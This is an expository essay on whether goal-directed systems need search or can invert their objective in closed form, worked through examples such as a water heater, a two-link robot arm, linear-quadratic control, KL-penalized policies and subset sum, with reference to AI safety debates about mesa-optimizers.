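# When an Objective Can Be Inverted, and Whether That Removes the Need for Search

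## What inverting an objective means, and what counts as search

Goal-directed systems act to bring about a particular outcome. Thermostats, guided missiles, chess programs and animals all fit that loose description, and so do many AI systems that run on neural networks. Some of these systems use a formula to get from a goal to an action, while others try out possibilities and keep the best one. Several AI safety researchers suspect that the second kind is more likely to go badly wrong in unfamiliar situations.

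A water heater with a timer holds 100 litres at 15 °C, and its owner wants the water at 40 °C. Ignoring heat losses, its 3-kilowatt element warms the water by about 0.43 °C a minute, so the controller divides the required 25 °C rise by 0.43 and switches the element on for 58 minutes. A delivery van with ten addresses to visit can take them in 3,628,800 different orders. A simple route planner uses a table of driving times to calculate the total for each order, and keeps the quickest. Both systems do what their owners want, but only the planner has to consider actions other than the one it selects.

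A few terms make the contrast exact. An *objective* is a function that scores an action or plan in a given situation; for the van it is the total driving time, with less counting as better. A *forward model* is a function that predicts the outcome of an action. The heater's forward model is the rule that *t* minutes of heating add 0.43*t* degrees, and the van's is the table of driving times. The *solution map* is the function from a situation and a goal to the best action. If U(s, g, a) is the score of action a in situation s when the goal is g, the solution map is

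π*(s, g) = the action a for which U(s, g, a) is highest,

and *inverting the objective* means computing π*. A *closed form* is an expression that gives the solution in a fixed number of standard operations, without comparing candidates. The heater has one: t = (g − s) / 0.43, a subtraction and a division. *Search* means generating candidate actions or plans, scoring them against an objective, and using the scores to choose.

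Under these definitions, search is a property of the method, not the task. The heater could also have arrived at 58 by running its forward model for one minute, then two, then three, and stopping at the best result. Anyone judging a system therefore has to ask separately whether the task can be done without search and whether the system searches.

Methods also differ in when they do the work. The usual terms come from *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post by the AI safety company Conjecture. *Direct optimization* works out a solution from scratch for each new situation at run time, when the system is in use. *Amortization* does the work for many solutions in advance, usually by training a network to predict them, so that each later answer takes little computation.

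### Two things people mean by "invertible"

People who call an objective invertible usually mean one of two things. They may mean that the equation f(a) = g, where f is the forward model, has exactly one solution, so the goal determines the action. Or they may mean that a formula for the best action is known, whether or not the goal determines that action. Neither is strictly an inversion of the objective itself, since thousands of actions may share a middling score and the system needs the one with the top score. The heater has both properties, so it doesn't show that a problem can have either one without the other.

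Suppose two pumps fill a tank. Pump A delivers one litre per unit of power and pump B delivers two, so power settings (a, b) deliver f(a, b) = a + 2b litres. If the goal is ten litres, (10, 0) and (0, 5) both work, so f has no unique inverse. Now suppose that wear on the pumps grows as a² + b², and the owner wants as little wear as possible. Calculus then gives a = g/5 and b = 2g/5 for a goal of g litres. For ten litres, the settings are 2 and 4, with a wear of 20, compared with 100 for pump A alone and 25 for pump B alone. Once someone has derived this formula, the controller can use it for any amount of water without trying worse settings.

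Conversely, an objective can lack a closed-form inverse and still be easy to invert numerically. The function f(a) = a⁵ + a always rises, so every goal g has exactly one action that hits it, but no formula made of arithmetic and roots gives that action for every g. A program has to approximate it. It proposes a value, checks whether f comes out too high or too low, halves the interval, and repeats. This is search under the definition above, but it takes very little computation, since twenty halvings narrow the interval about a millionfold.

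### The claim in its strict and weak forms

The idea that search is the mark of goal-directed behaviour has a strict and a weak version. The strict version is that a goal-directed system must search because its objective cannot be inverted. The weak version is only that *hard* goals require search.

The claim seems to have no standard statement. Its parts appear separately, in arguments about what an optimizer is and about which trained networks to worry about, and writers who come close to making the claim tend to allow exceptions. For instance, they generally agree that an agent could directly invert a simple enough utility function (a function that scores states of the world), and that a lookup table would be enough in a simple enough world.

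Those exceptions refute both the premise and the inference of the strict form. The heater's objective has a usable inverse, so the premise that objectives have none is false. The inference that a system without a formula must try out candidates also fails, because the system could use a lookup table or a network that has learned to guess the answer.

A better-known counterexample is the target-seeking torpedo in Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943). *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* defends purpose as a scientific concept, and calls behaviour purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed towards attaining a goal. The torpedo meets this definition, but a clock does not, because its hands move in an orderly way towards no final condition. The paper attributes the torpedo's success to negative feedback, in which the error between the torpedo's heading and the target's direction controls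 the steering at each moment. In the simplest version, the rudder angle is a constant multiplied by the error, so the mechanism repeats one multiplication many times a second and never compares alternative courses.

Prediction does not require search either. Rosenblueth and colleagues pointed out that a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be, and that some machines do the same. They graded such behaviour by how many paths the pursuer has to foresee. The cat has to foresee only the mouse's path, while someone throwing a stone at a moving target has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. This grading does not require the pursuer to compare possible courses of action.

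A defender of the strict form could reply that the 1943 definition is too generous, because it deliberately leaves out the object's internal organization and uses the words "may be interpreted", which the paper admits are vague. This is a fair complaint, but more recent definitions based on behaviour have the same consequence. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) discusses one by MacDermott and colleagues, on which a decision is goal-directed to the extent that it is "well-predicted by the hypothesis" that it optimizes some utility function. In the running example, a mouse in a maze has minimal goal-directedness towards the cheese if it wanders at random, and maximal goal-directedness if it always takes the uniquely best turn. A mouse that followed a formula would score as high as one that compared routes. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone can measure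 goal-directedness objectively, but their doubts concern how one specifies the goal and the agent, and do not support making search a condition.

The defender can define goal-directedness by what happens inside the system and require search there. The strict form is then true by definition, and all it implies about thermostats and torpedoes is that we should stop calling them goal-directed.

The remaining weak form is a much more serious proposal, but it becomes true by definition if a "hard" goal just means one that needs search. To be a substantive claim, it needs an independent measure of difficulty, such as the number of options, the number of steps to the goal, or how far the other parties can interfere.

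### Selection and control

The closest thing to a source for the weak form is *Selection vs Control* (2019), an essay by the alignment researcher Abram Demski, which argues that the word "optimizer" covers two kinds of process that should be kept apart. A *selection* process constructs a candidate, gets feedback on how good it is, and tries again. It can try any element of the space it is working in, earlier trials don't spoil later ones, and only the final output matters. Demski's first example is simulated annealing, a standard algorithm that improves a solution by repeated random changes. A *control* process gets only one path through the world. It reads its sensors and moves its actuators, and every step matters because it affects both how well things go and what the process can do next.

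Demski admits to having no formal statement of the distinction and explains it through examples. A thermostat has a sensor, an actuator and a policy of correcting the temperature whenever it is off. It is a controller and contains no selection. A chess program is also a controller, because it plays each game once and every move counts, but before each move it considers and evaluates many continuations. Demski describes this as "implementing a control process using a selection process" and calls it the best way we know of building very powerful controllers. This is roughly the weak form. It was a remark about engineering practice in 2019, and Demski did not argue that powerful controllers *must* work this way.

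The guided missile falls between these cases. It can use a simple model of the world to track its target, and it can represent its objective within that model. But Demski suggests that any planning it does probably comes from explicit formulae. He is not sure about actual missiles, but a small calculation shows that this is possible. Suppose a pursuer flies at 50 metres a second, and its target is 400 metres to the east, flying north at 30 metres a second. To meet the target, the pursuer must match its northward speed of 30. That leaves √(50² − 30²) = 40 metres a second for the eastward part, so the two meet after ten seconds, 300 metres north of where the target is now. The calculation predicts where the target will be and gives a heading that reaches it, without considering any other heading.

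Demski was responding to a definition in an earlier write-up on mesa-optimizers, which are trained models that themselves run an optimization process and whose objective may differ from the one they were trained on. The write-up reserved the word "optimizer" for systems that search internally through possible outputs or plans. By that standard the missile has no goal. Demski did not call the definition wrong, but he thought that things become agent-like at some stage before they search.

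After the essay appeared, Demski and a correspondent discussed how far the missile's method extends. Demski thought that controllers of this type, with a world model and a represented objective but no search, might be simple enough for training to produce. If so, a safeguard that detects the heavy computation of an internal search would miss them. His correspondent wanted to know which tasks allow such a policy. He would have been somewhat surprised if plain functions could still represent the best policy for a rocket that must also pick out a good target in an area by itself and choose a trajectory that evades countermeasures.

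I̶n the terms used above, the worry is that the closed form depended on the target's holding its course.

Once the target can react, the best heading depends on what the target will do about it, so the triangle no longer determines the answer. As counterevidence, the correspondent noted that AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, networks that play the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2, did well in fairly complex settings with no explicit search in their architecture. They might have searched internally, though the correspondent doubted it. Neither party claimed to have settled the matter, and an intuition about evasive rockets is weak evidence for a general law.

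Another of Demski's readers thought he had the relation between search and control backwards, and that search is a fallback for when nobody has worked out how the inputs affect the result. If a hot tub is too cold, no sequence of switching the heater on and off will beat leaving it on, so someone who understands the tub has nothing to search for. This is close to the weak form, except that the reason for searching is ignorance rather than difficulty. Demski answered with chess, which I think is the stronger example. Its rules are fully known and it has no chance or hidden information, yet search is at its most useful there.

 

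A player who knows the complete forward model of chess can test any move but may still lack the solution map, which would produce a good one.

*On Goal-Models* (Ngo, 2026) instead measures difficulty by distance from the goal. A rocket fixed on its target checks whether it is on track and adjusts, without calculating how bad it would be to miss in each direction. A chief executive keeping a company on a steady course does something similar. But a high school student who wants to run a major company is too far from that goal to steer there, and must first choose between plans by how likely each is to succeed. One reader objected that the student is still a controller in Demski's sense, because the student has only one career. That is right, and it is also true of the chess program. Both compare their options in a model before the single real attempt.

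Some comparisons, however, don't need a model. *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021) distinguishes search on an internal representation from search on the world itself, and notes that Demski's selectors include biological evolution, which tries out real organisms. It also notes that many feedback controllers work well even when the designer's model of the system is slightly wrong. The missile's triangle tolerates such errors only if the missile keeps recalculating it.

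### The dispute over the word "search"

Much of the disagreement about whether capable systems search is about what the word "search" means. The clearest example is an exchange between two alignment researchers, Ivan Vendrov and John Wentworth. In *Does it need to be either "pure search" or "no search"?*, Vendrov (2022) defended the view that gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, does not particularly favour networks that search. By search he meant a process that "evaluates a number of candidates before returning the best one", and he counted a process as more search-like the more candidates it evaluated. His central examples were A*, a route-finding algorithm that extends the most promising partial path first, and gradient descent itself, which improves a candidate by many small steps. His central example of something that does not search was the thermostat.

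For Wentworth, by contrast, a general search process takes in a problem or objective from a broad class and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well. Listing actions and evaluating their consequences is one way to do this, but it is extremely inefficient. Better methods rely on it less, and people solving a difficult problem spend most of their effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies. Vendrov started from the same observation but concluded that if people directly evaluate only a few dozen possibilities, their reasoning is not very search-like.

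Vendrov's test case was Gauss-Jordan elimination, which solves a set of linear equations by adding and subtracting multiples of the rows. He found it strange to call this search, because it computes the answer without evaluating any possibilities. Yet Wentworth's description of search appears to include it. Another participant objected that the description would also include lookup tables, and was told that it excludes methods specific to a small number of problems. Wentworth held that this broad sense of search is the historical one in AI, and the one that arguments about mesa-optimizers depend on.

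From here on, "search" has the narrow sense, because the broad sense is no use for testing a claim about inversion. If solving the equations by a general formula counts as searching, then inverting an objective is a way of searching rather than an alternative to it, and the weak form becomes very hard to refute. (The strict form fails in either sense, since a thermostat solves one kind of problem and compares nothing.) The broad sense does have some merit, because a system that can accept almost any objective and return a good plan is worth worrying about however it gets the plan. But how wide a range of objectives a system can handle is a separate question from whether it searches.

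Gradient descent is a borderline case of search in the narrow sense. Readers of the essay *Optimisation*, which contrasts outcomes that arise by selection with outcomes that arise by prediction, disagreed about how to classify it. One objected that it has no pool of candidates, no acceptance or rejection, and no competition. Another replied that it selects among all the possible small steps. Under the definition above, it counts as search when a system uses it to choose an action, because it generates a series of candidates and uses the objective to determine where to go next. But the amount of search can be small. Vendrov considered a network that takes five such steps through a space of a billion parameters and then acts, and would not have called it very search-like, since most of the optimization happens in whatever set up the starting point.

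Where and when the search happens also matters. As Demski noted, engineers and evolution both arrive at good controllers by trying many bad ones, so a system that compares nothing at run time may owe all its competence to earlier comparisons. Someone could use this to defend the strict form, by claiming that every goal-directed system has search somewhere in its history. That may be true, but it is a claim about where such systems come from, and it would not help anyone recognize one from what it does when it acts.

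A planner with better guidance would waste less effort on poor candidates. Vendrov remarks that an infinitely efficient search "is just optimal control", because it never considers a suboptimal action. Such a planner would propose only the right action, so an observer who counted candidates could not tell it from the water heater.

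## Checking whether the objective has a closed-form solution

Someone who wants to know whether a task needs search can begin with the objective, before looking at the system. They can check, in this order, whether a solution exists, whether it is unique, whether it is stable (so that small errors in the inputs cause only small errors in the answer), and whether anyone can write it down and evaluate it with an acceptable amount of computation. Mathematicians call a problem well posed if it passes the first three checks. The order matters because a formula will often return a number even when no solution exists. For example, if the water in the heater is at 15 °C and its owner wants it at 10 °C, the heater's formula gives a heating time of −11.6 minutes.

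### A two-link arm

Imagine a robot arm lying flat on a table, with its shoulder at the point (0, 0) and two links, each one metre long. Let q₁ be the shoulder angle, measured from the x-axis, and q₂ the angle by which the elbow bends away from the line of the first link. The forward model gives the position of the hand:

x = cos q₁ + cos(q₁ + q₂)
y = sin q₁ + sin(q₁ + q₂)

A controller needs the reverse, from hand position to joint angles, which roboticists call *inverse kinematics*. The derivation in the University of Illinois' *Inverse Kinematics*, a chapter of a robotics textbook, starts from the fact that only the elbow affects the hand's distance from the shoulder. Squaring the two equations and adding them removes q₁:

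x² + y² = 2 + 2 cos q₂

For a target at (1, 1), the left side is 2, so cos q₂ = 0 and the elbow angle is either 90° or −90°. The shoulder then has to turn the bent arm so that the hand lies in the target's direction, 45°. With the shoulder at 0° and the elbow at 90°, the hand is already at (1, 1). With the shoulder at 0° and the elbow at −90°, the hand is at (1, −1), in the direction −45°, so the shoulder has to turn by 90°. The two exact solutions for (shoulder, elbow) are (0°, 90°) and (90°, −90°).

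The formula alone shows that a target at (2, 1) fails the existence check. Its squared distance is 5, which would require cos q₂ = 1.5, and no angle has that cosine. Lynch and Park (2024), in *Inverse Kinematics*, describe the general pattern when the first link is longer than the second. The hand can reach a ring around the shoulder, with two solutions for each point between the ring's edges, one for each point on the edges and none elsewhere. When the links are equal, the hole in the ring shrinks to a point at the shoulder. The hand reaches that point at any shoulder angle when the arm folds back on itself, so there are infinitely many solutions.

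Both answers for (1, 1) are stable, since moving the target one centimetre towards the shoulder changes the elbow angle by only about 0.8°. The effect is much larger near full stretch, where a target 2 metres away needs a straight elbow and one 1.99 metres away needs a bend of 11.5°. It is larger still close to the shoulder, which has to turn about 90° to move the hand from (0.01, 0) to (0, 0.01), although those points are only 1.4 centimetres apart. An exact formula can therefore be useless if the robot's camera misplaces the target by a centimetre.

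Adding a third one-metre link removes uniqueness altogether. The last link can point in any direction φ that keeps the wrist within two metres of the shoulder. The wrist is then at (1 − cos φ, 1 − sin φ), and the two-link formula gives the other angles. For example, φ can be anything from 0°, which puts the wrist at (0, 1), to 90°, which puts it at (1, 0). According to the University of Illinois textbook, an arm with more joints than the task has coordinates usually has either no solution or a continuous family of them.

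Even with two links, the formula for the angles is not yet a solution map, which has to return the *best* action. Suppose a post stands at (1, 0). The first answer puts the elbow exactly there, so only the second will do. Or suppose that the arm starts out straight along the x-axis and its owner wants the joints to turn as little as possible. The first answer then takes 90° of movement in total and the second takes 180°. The textbook's advice for such cases is to loop through the solutions. That is search, although with two candidates it is hardly worth the name. (Taking the average is no help. It gives (45°, 0°), which leaves the hand 59 centimetres beyond the target, a trap for networks that learn from both answers.)

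The fourth check is how much work a closed-form solution takes, both to derive and to run. For a two-link arm, the run-time computation is only an inverse cosine and a few arctangents. Most of the work is in the derivation, which engineers have to repeat for each new arrangement of joints. The two-link formula still helps solve a common three-joint arm working in three dimensions, which has up to four solutions. For arbitrary arrangements, there may be no closed form, according to Northwestern University's *Inverse Kinematics of Open Chains*. Engineers then use an iterative method that improves an initial guess and finds at most one solution.

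### Linear-quadratic control

The arm has to find one pose. In many tasks, an action also changes what the system will face later. Some of these tasks still don't require planning, and linear-quadratic control is the standard example.

Let x be a cart's distance from a marker, and suppose that at each step the controller moves the cart by u, so that x′ = x + u. Each step costs x² + u², which penalizes both being away from the marker and making large movements, and the controller wants the lowest total over an unlimited number of steps. Suppose the lowest achievable total from x is Px², for some number P not yet known. The total has to equal the cost of the present step plus the lowest total from wherever the cart ends up:

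Px² = the minimum over u of [x² + u² + P(x + u)²]

The expression in brackets is a bowl-shaped function of u, so it has a single lowest point, where its slope 2u + 2P(x + u) is zero. That gives u = −Px/(1 + P). Putting this back into the equation and cancelling x² leaves P = 1 + P/(1 + P), which simplifies to

P² = P + 1

The positive root is P ≈ 1.618, the golden ratio. The other root is ruled out because a total of squares can't be negative. The best action is therefore u ≈ −0.618x. From x = 10 the cart moves to 3.82, then to 1.46, and so on, for a total of about 162. Jumping straight to the marker would give a total of 200, and halving the distance at each step would give about 167. The controller multiplies the current distance by −0.618, without evaluating these alternatives or any other future course of action.

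The general version replaces x and u with lists of numbers and the cost weights with matrices. UW CTRL's *Linear Quadratic Regulator*, a set of course notes, lists three assumptions: linear dynamics, a quadratic cost, and no further constraints such as actuator limits or obstacles. Over an unlimited horizon, a finite answer also requires that the controls can stabilize the system. *LQR*, a chapter of a draft textbook on control and reinforcement learning, gives the example of two inverted pendulums, each with its own motor, where one motor is broken. The calculation never converges because the cost of the fallen pendulum keeps growing.

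As for stability, an error of one centimetre in measuring x changes the action by only 0.618 centimetres. Errors in the model are a more serious concern. According to *LQR*, the method drew much practical criticism in the 1970s because its controllers tended to excite motions that the model had left out. The formula gives the best action for the model, but the real machine may differ from the model.

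What happens when the goal changes? If the cost is qx² + ru², the same derivation gives

P = (q + √(q² + 4qr))/2 and u = −Px/(r + P)

Doubling the penalty on movement (q = 1, r = 2) gives P = 2 and u = −0.5x. Raising it to r = 6 gives P = 3 and u = −x/3. For a target at g, the controller uses x − g in place of x, so with the original r = 1, a cart at 10 with a target at 4 moves by about −3.7. The UW CTRL notes use the same substitution to make a system follow a trajectory.

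A system can thus accept a new goal and pursue it optimally without searching, so seeing a system adapt when its goal is changed doesn't prove that it searches. However, this system can accept only a narrow range of goals. For example, no choice of q, r and g expresses "reach the marker, but never cross the line at 3".

### A penalty for departing from a default policy

The third example has discrete actions, which usually rule out calculus. It gets round this by choosing probabilities, which vary continuously. Suppose a system has a default policy π₀, the probabilities with which it would act if nobody gave it a goal. Write u(a) for the reward of action a (no longer a movement, as it was for the cart). The system has to choose new probabilities π that maximize

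J(π) = Σ π(a)u(a) − λ Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a))

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* of π from π₀, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another, and λ sets the price of departing. The solution is

π*(a) = π₀(a) exp(u(a)/λ)/Z, where Z = Σ π₀(a) exp(u(a)/λ)

Rearranging the formula to express u(a) in terms of π*(a) and substituting that into J gives J(π) = λ log Z − λKL(π‖π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence in the second is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise. So π* is the only maximizer of J, provided that Z is finite.

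With three actions and λ = 1 the calculation looks like this:

| Action | Default probability | Reward | Default × exp(reward) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.53 |

The fourth column adds up to Z ≈ 2.793, and dividing by Z gives the last column. The new policy has an expected reward of 1.35 and a penalty of 0.32, for a net of 1.03. Always choosing C would give a reward of 2 but a penalty of 1.61, for a net of 0.39, and keeping to the default gives a net of 0.7. With λ = 10 the probabilities stay close to the default, at about 0.46, 0.31 and 0.23. With λ = 0.1 the system almost always picks C.

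Stability also depends on λ. Overestimating one reward by 0.1 multiplies that action's odds by exp(0.1/λ). This raises the odds by about 11 per cent at λ = 1, but multiplies them by about 22,000 at λ = 0.01. As the penalty shrinks, the policy approaches one that always picks the action with the highest score, and a tiny error can change which action that is.

The formula avoids a search over the infinitely many possible settings of the probabilities, but not a search over the actions. To compute Z, a program scores all three actions, and it then uses the scores to choose one. That is search by the definition used here, and it is exhaustive because the program scores every action.

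### Decision problems that become linear

The same penalty is more useful in problems with many steps. Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* describes a class of these problems in which the penalty makes the planning equation linear. Each state x has a cost q(x), and without control the system moves from x to x′ with probability p(x′|x). The controller may change these probabilities, but it incurs a penalty equal to the KL divergence between its own probabilities and the default ones.

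Let v(x) be the lowest expected total cost from x onwards. The ordinary planning equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, sets v(x) equal to the smallest achievable sum of the present cost and the expected v of the next state. Here the choice at each step has the same form as the three-action example, with −v(x′) as the reward and λ = 1. The formula for π* therefore gives the best probabilities, and the minimum in the equation disappears:

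v(x) = q(x) − log Σ p(x′|x) exp(−v(x′))

This still contains a logarithm and exponentials. Todorov's step was to work with z(x) = exp(−v(x)), which he called the *desirability* of a state. Taking exponentials of both sides gives

z(x) = exp(−q(x)) Σ p(x′|x) z(x′)

Every unknown z now appears only multiplied by a known number. A small case shows how it works. A walker is in a corridor with an exit at one end, a middle cell and a dead end. By default the walker goes either way from the middle with equal probability, and always returns from the dead end. Each step taken outside the exit costs 1, and the exit costs nothing, so its desirability is 1. The other two satisfy

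z(middle) = 0.368 × (0.5 + 0.5 z(dead end))
z(dead end) = 0.368 × z(middle)

The desirability is about 0.197 for the middle and 0.073 for the dead end. If we multiply the default probabilities by the desirabilities and rescale the results to sum to 1, we find that the walker in the middle should head for the exit with probability 0.93. The controller still compares the two neighbouring cells, but it does not look further ahead, because the desirabilities already account for everything that could happen later.

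*Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) tested this on larger problems. One was finding the shortest path from every node to a chosen destination in a map of internet routers with 190,914 nodes. The linear method was about five times faster than an exact dynamic-programming algorithm, and rounding its answers down gave every path length correctly. On a simulated car that has to climb a hill and park, it was about 10 times faster than one standard planning method and 100 times faster than another.

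Linearity also helps with new goals. Suppose a system has stored the desirabilities for several final costs gᵢ. If a new final cost g satisfies exp(−g) = Σ wᵢ exp(−gᵢ) for some weights wᵢ, then the new desirabilities are the same weighted sum of the old ones, and the system doesn't need to solve the equations again. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* builds on the same mathematics. In its simulations, the task was to find the lowest-cost path to the bottom of a seven-level tree with two branches at each point and random costs. Starting from one default policy that treated all branches alike, the method achieved near-optimal average costs without relearning the default for each task.

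These results assume that the controller sets the probabilities of the next state directly, whereas most real controllers choose from a set of actions whose effects are partly random. In *Action-Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Kullback–Leibler Cost*, Bušić and Meyn (2018) say the assumption of an essentially unconstrained input is crucial, and give randomness from nature as an example that violates it. Todorov acknowledged a closely related limit, that the controls and the noise must be able to cause the same changes of state. This rules out a boat whose engine pushes only forwards and backwards in a wind that blows sideways.

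### When the formula is too long to compute

The derivation of π* also holds when a is an entire plan rather than a single action, with π₀ as the probability that the system would follow that plan by default. The formula is still exact, but for plans of 20 steps with 10 choices at each step, Z has 10²⁰ terms. A computer that added a billion terms every second would need about 3,200 years to compute Z.

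The calculation can be manageable if each step's reward depends only on the current state. Many plans then share the same remaining steps, and the program can add up each shared remainder once. On a road map with 1,000 junctions and 10 exits from each, working backwards through 20 steps takes about 200,000 multiplications. *Linearly Solvable Mean-Field Traffic Routing Games* (2019) uses this method for drivers choosing routes, with one matrix multiplication per step. The method doesn't generally work when the reward depends on the whole plan. For example, if an editor grades a 20-sentence letter as a whole, and each sentence has 10 candidates, the value of the last sentence may depend on all 19 before it, so in general the program has no shared remainders to reuse.

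Sampling is another way to avoid the full sum. Z is the average of exp(u(a)/λ) over plans drawn from the default policy, so a program can estimate it from a sample of those plans. Todorov derived a version of this for his problems, in which the desirability of a state is an average over random paths to the goal. The estimate is good only if the sample includes the plans that contribute most to the average. If one default plan in a million is any good, a sample of a thousand will miss all the good ones 99.9 per cent of the time. And a program that draws plans, scores them and favours those with high scores is searching again. Whether a formula for the best policy removes the need for search therefore also depends on how many terms it contains and whether they share enough structure to add up quickly.

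### What destroys these solutions

A small change to a problem can remove its closed form. Suppose the cart's motor can move it at most one unit per step. At x = 10 the formula gives −6.18, which exceeds that limit, but moving by −1 is still the best choice for this cart. Capping the formula's output in this way does not work for a vehicle with momentum and weak brakes, which has to start braking earlier than it would under the unconstrained formula. By the time the formula gives a force greater than the brakes can supply, it is too late to stop at the target.

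Obstacles are a bigger problem because they can split the set of good answers in two. A robot with a pillar between itself and its goal can pass on the left or the right, but the midpoint of the two routes runs into the pillar. The cost function no longer has a single minimum, so setting its slope to zero finds one local minimum without showing whether another is lower. Obstacles can also make the best policy depend on noise. In the standard linear-quadratic problem, the best policy is the same with or without random disturbances, as *Embodied sensorimotor control* notes in reviewing models of movement. By contrast, *LQR* describes a robot that can reach a pot of gold by driving through a narrow gap between two dangerous obstacles. The robot should take the gap if it moves exactly as commanded, but go the long way round if one move in ten goes in a random direction.

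When the choices are discrete, the objective has no slope. Todorov wrote, "Discrete optimization problems rarely have analytical solutions", and his method replaces discrete actions with continuous probabilities. For problems with a fixed set of actions, he solved the continuous version and then picked the nearest allowed action. In a machine-repair problem with ten levels of spending, the resulting policy cost 0.9 per cent more than the optimum, compared with 64 per cent more for a random policy. He had no theoretical bound on the error, so it might be larger on other problems.

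When the dynamics are nonlinear, the formula may still work in a small region. Balancing a pendulum upright is approximately linear, because the sine of a small angle is close to the angle. At 10° from upright the approximation is wrong by half a per cent, but at 90° it is 57 per cent too high. A linear controller can therefore keep the pendulum up but can't swing it up from hanging. A common remedy is *iterative LQR*. A program starts with a trial trajectory, approximates the dynamics and cost around it, solves the resulting linear-quadratic problem, simulates the new controls on the full model, and repeats the process from the trajectory this produces. Each round contains a closed-form step, but the whole procedure is a light form of search, like gradient descent.

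### Iteration inside "closed-form" routines

Even the standard linear-quadratic solution is not always an explicit formula, because it depends on P, which is found by solving a *Riccati equation*. With a single state variable, this equation is quadratic, as explained in lecture notes from the Czech Technical University, and can be solved with the quadratic formula. With many state variables, P is a matrix, and software usually has to approximate it by iteration.

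The simplest method works backwards from the last step. For the cart, a final cost of x² gives P = 1, and repeatedly applying the rule P ← 1 + P/(1 + P) produces the values 1, 3/2, 8/5, 21/13 and so on, which approach 1.618. The numerators and denominators are Fibonacci numbers, a connection that McCausland worked out for this system in *A Simple Optimal Control Sequence in Terms of Fibonacci Numbers*.

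Another method uses eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix stretches certain directions. For the cart, the relevant matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), and its eigenvalues are 2.618 and 0.382. The smaller eigenvalue is the fraction of the distance that remains after each step, and the direction stretched by the larger one gives P. SciPy, a scientific computing library, solves the general equation with a related but more robust method. There is no general formula for the eigenvalues of large matrices that uses only arithmetic and roots, so these routines also iterate internally.

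They can also fail even when a unique solution exists. *Discrete-time algebraic Riccati equation (DARE)* explains that the eigenvalues come in pairs whose product is 1, and that the basic method becomes unreliable when a pair lies close to the boundary between shrinking and growing. If the objective penalizes moving the cart 10,000 times as heavily as being away from the marker, the two eigenvalues are about 0.990 and 1.010. In a large problem, rounding errors can make such pairs hard to separate, and SciPy's routine reports an error when it can't separate them.

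Each pass of this hidden iteration computes the exact controller for a problem one step longer than the last. The successive values of P imply the controllers −0.5x, −0.6x and about −0.615x, which can look like a search through candidates, but the routine never scores them against each other. A planner for a cart with a fixed set of movements could use the same backward loop, but it would have to search, scoring every movement at each step and keeping the best. Someone inspecting the code therefore has to check both what each pass of the loop compares and when the loop runs. For the linear-quadratic cart, all of the iteration can take place before the cart first moves.

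## Estimating the cost when there is no closed form

The cart's problem takes little work to solve because it has so much structure. Finding a prize hidden at random in one of N closed boxes has no such structure. Opening an empty box rules out that box but gives no information about which of the others holds the prize, so no order of opening beats any other. The prize is equally likely to be at any position in the order, so the average number of trials is (N + 1)/2, or about N/2. For a million boxes, that is about 500,000. Programmers call an objective a *black box* if all they can do with it is submit a candidate and read the score.

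### How structure lowers the cost

Search takes fewer tries when the score of one candidate gives information about others. A bicycle lock with four ten-digit dials has 10,000 combinations, so a thief needs about 5,000 tries on average. If the lock is worn and clicks whenever a single dial is right, the thief can set the dials one at a time, in at most 40 tries.

Convexity helps in a similar way. A convex cost is bowl-shaped, like the cart's, so comparing two neighbouring settings shows which direction the minimum is in. A program can use this to find the lowest-cost setting among a million along a line by halving the range about twenty times. If there are many continuous settings, the program can use the gradient, which gives the slope in every direction. If the bowl curves ten times as sharply in its steepest direction as in its shallowest, 69 steps of gradient descent with a well-chosen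 step size bring the program a million times closer to the bottom, whether there are ten settings or ten thousand.

When different partial plans leave the same problem to finish, dynamic programming solves that problem only once, as in the road-map calculation. For the delivery van, the best way to finish a round depends only on where the van is and which addresses remain. Held and Karp used this fact in 1962 to cut the work for ten addresses from checking 3,628,800 complete orders to about 23,000 additions. For 20 addresses, their method takes about 100 million additions, compared with 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders. The work still more than doubles with each extra address, and at 60 addresses a computer doing a billion additions a second would need about 32,000 years.

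Pruning discards candidates without scoring them. A chess program that looks six turns ahead, with 35 legal moves at each turn, has 1.8 billion lines of play to consider. Once it has found a safe move, it can drop any alternative as soon as it finds one reply that makes that alternative no better than the safe move. Knuth and Moore showed in 1975 that a program which always looked at the best move first would have to score only 85,749 final positions. With the worst ordering it would save nothing, so the savings depend on how well the program guesses which moves are best.

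A formula and a blind enumeration are therefore the two ends of a range, and most practical methods lie somewhere between them.

### Easy to compute, hard to invert

Suppose a dispatcher has 40 crates of known weights and wants to load a lorry to exactly its limit. Adding up the weights of a chosen set takes at most 39 additions. Finding the set from the total is much harder, because there are 2⁴⁰ possible sets, about a trillion. A program working backward has only the final total, without the running totals that led to it, and each crate that may or may not be on the lorry doubles the number of possibilities. Near misses don't help much, since a set that is one kilogram too heavy may have hardly any crates in common with the right one.

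Computer scientists call this problem *subset sum*. Some cases are easy, such as when the crates weigh 1, 2, 4, 8 kilograms and so on. The heaviest crate that still fits must then always go on, so 40 comparisons are enough. For arbitrary weights, a program can split the crates into two groups of 20, list the million or so totals for each group, sort one list, and search it for the weight missing from each total in the other. The work then grows roughly as 2^(n/2) for n crates. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results by an OpenAI model, includes a method whose time grows as 2^(0.49n). For 40 crates, the change in the exponent alone would save about a quarter of the work.

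Subset sum belongs to *NP*, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in *polynomial time*. This means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. *P* is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anyone with the data can check a proposed group quickly, but no known method finds one significantly faster than trying every group.

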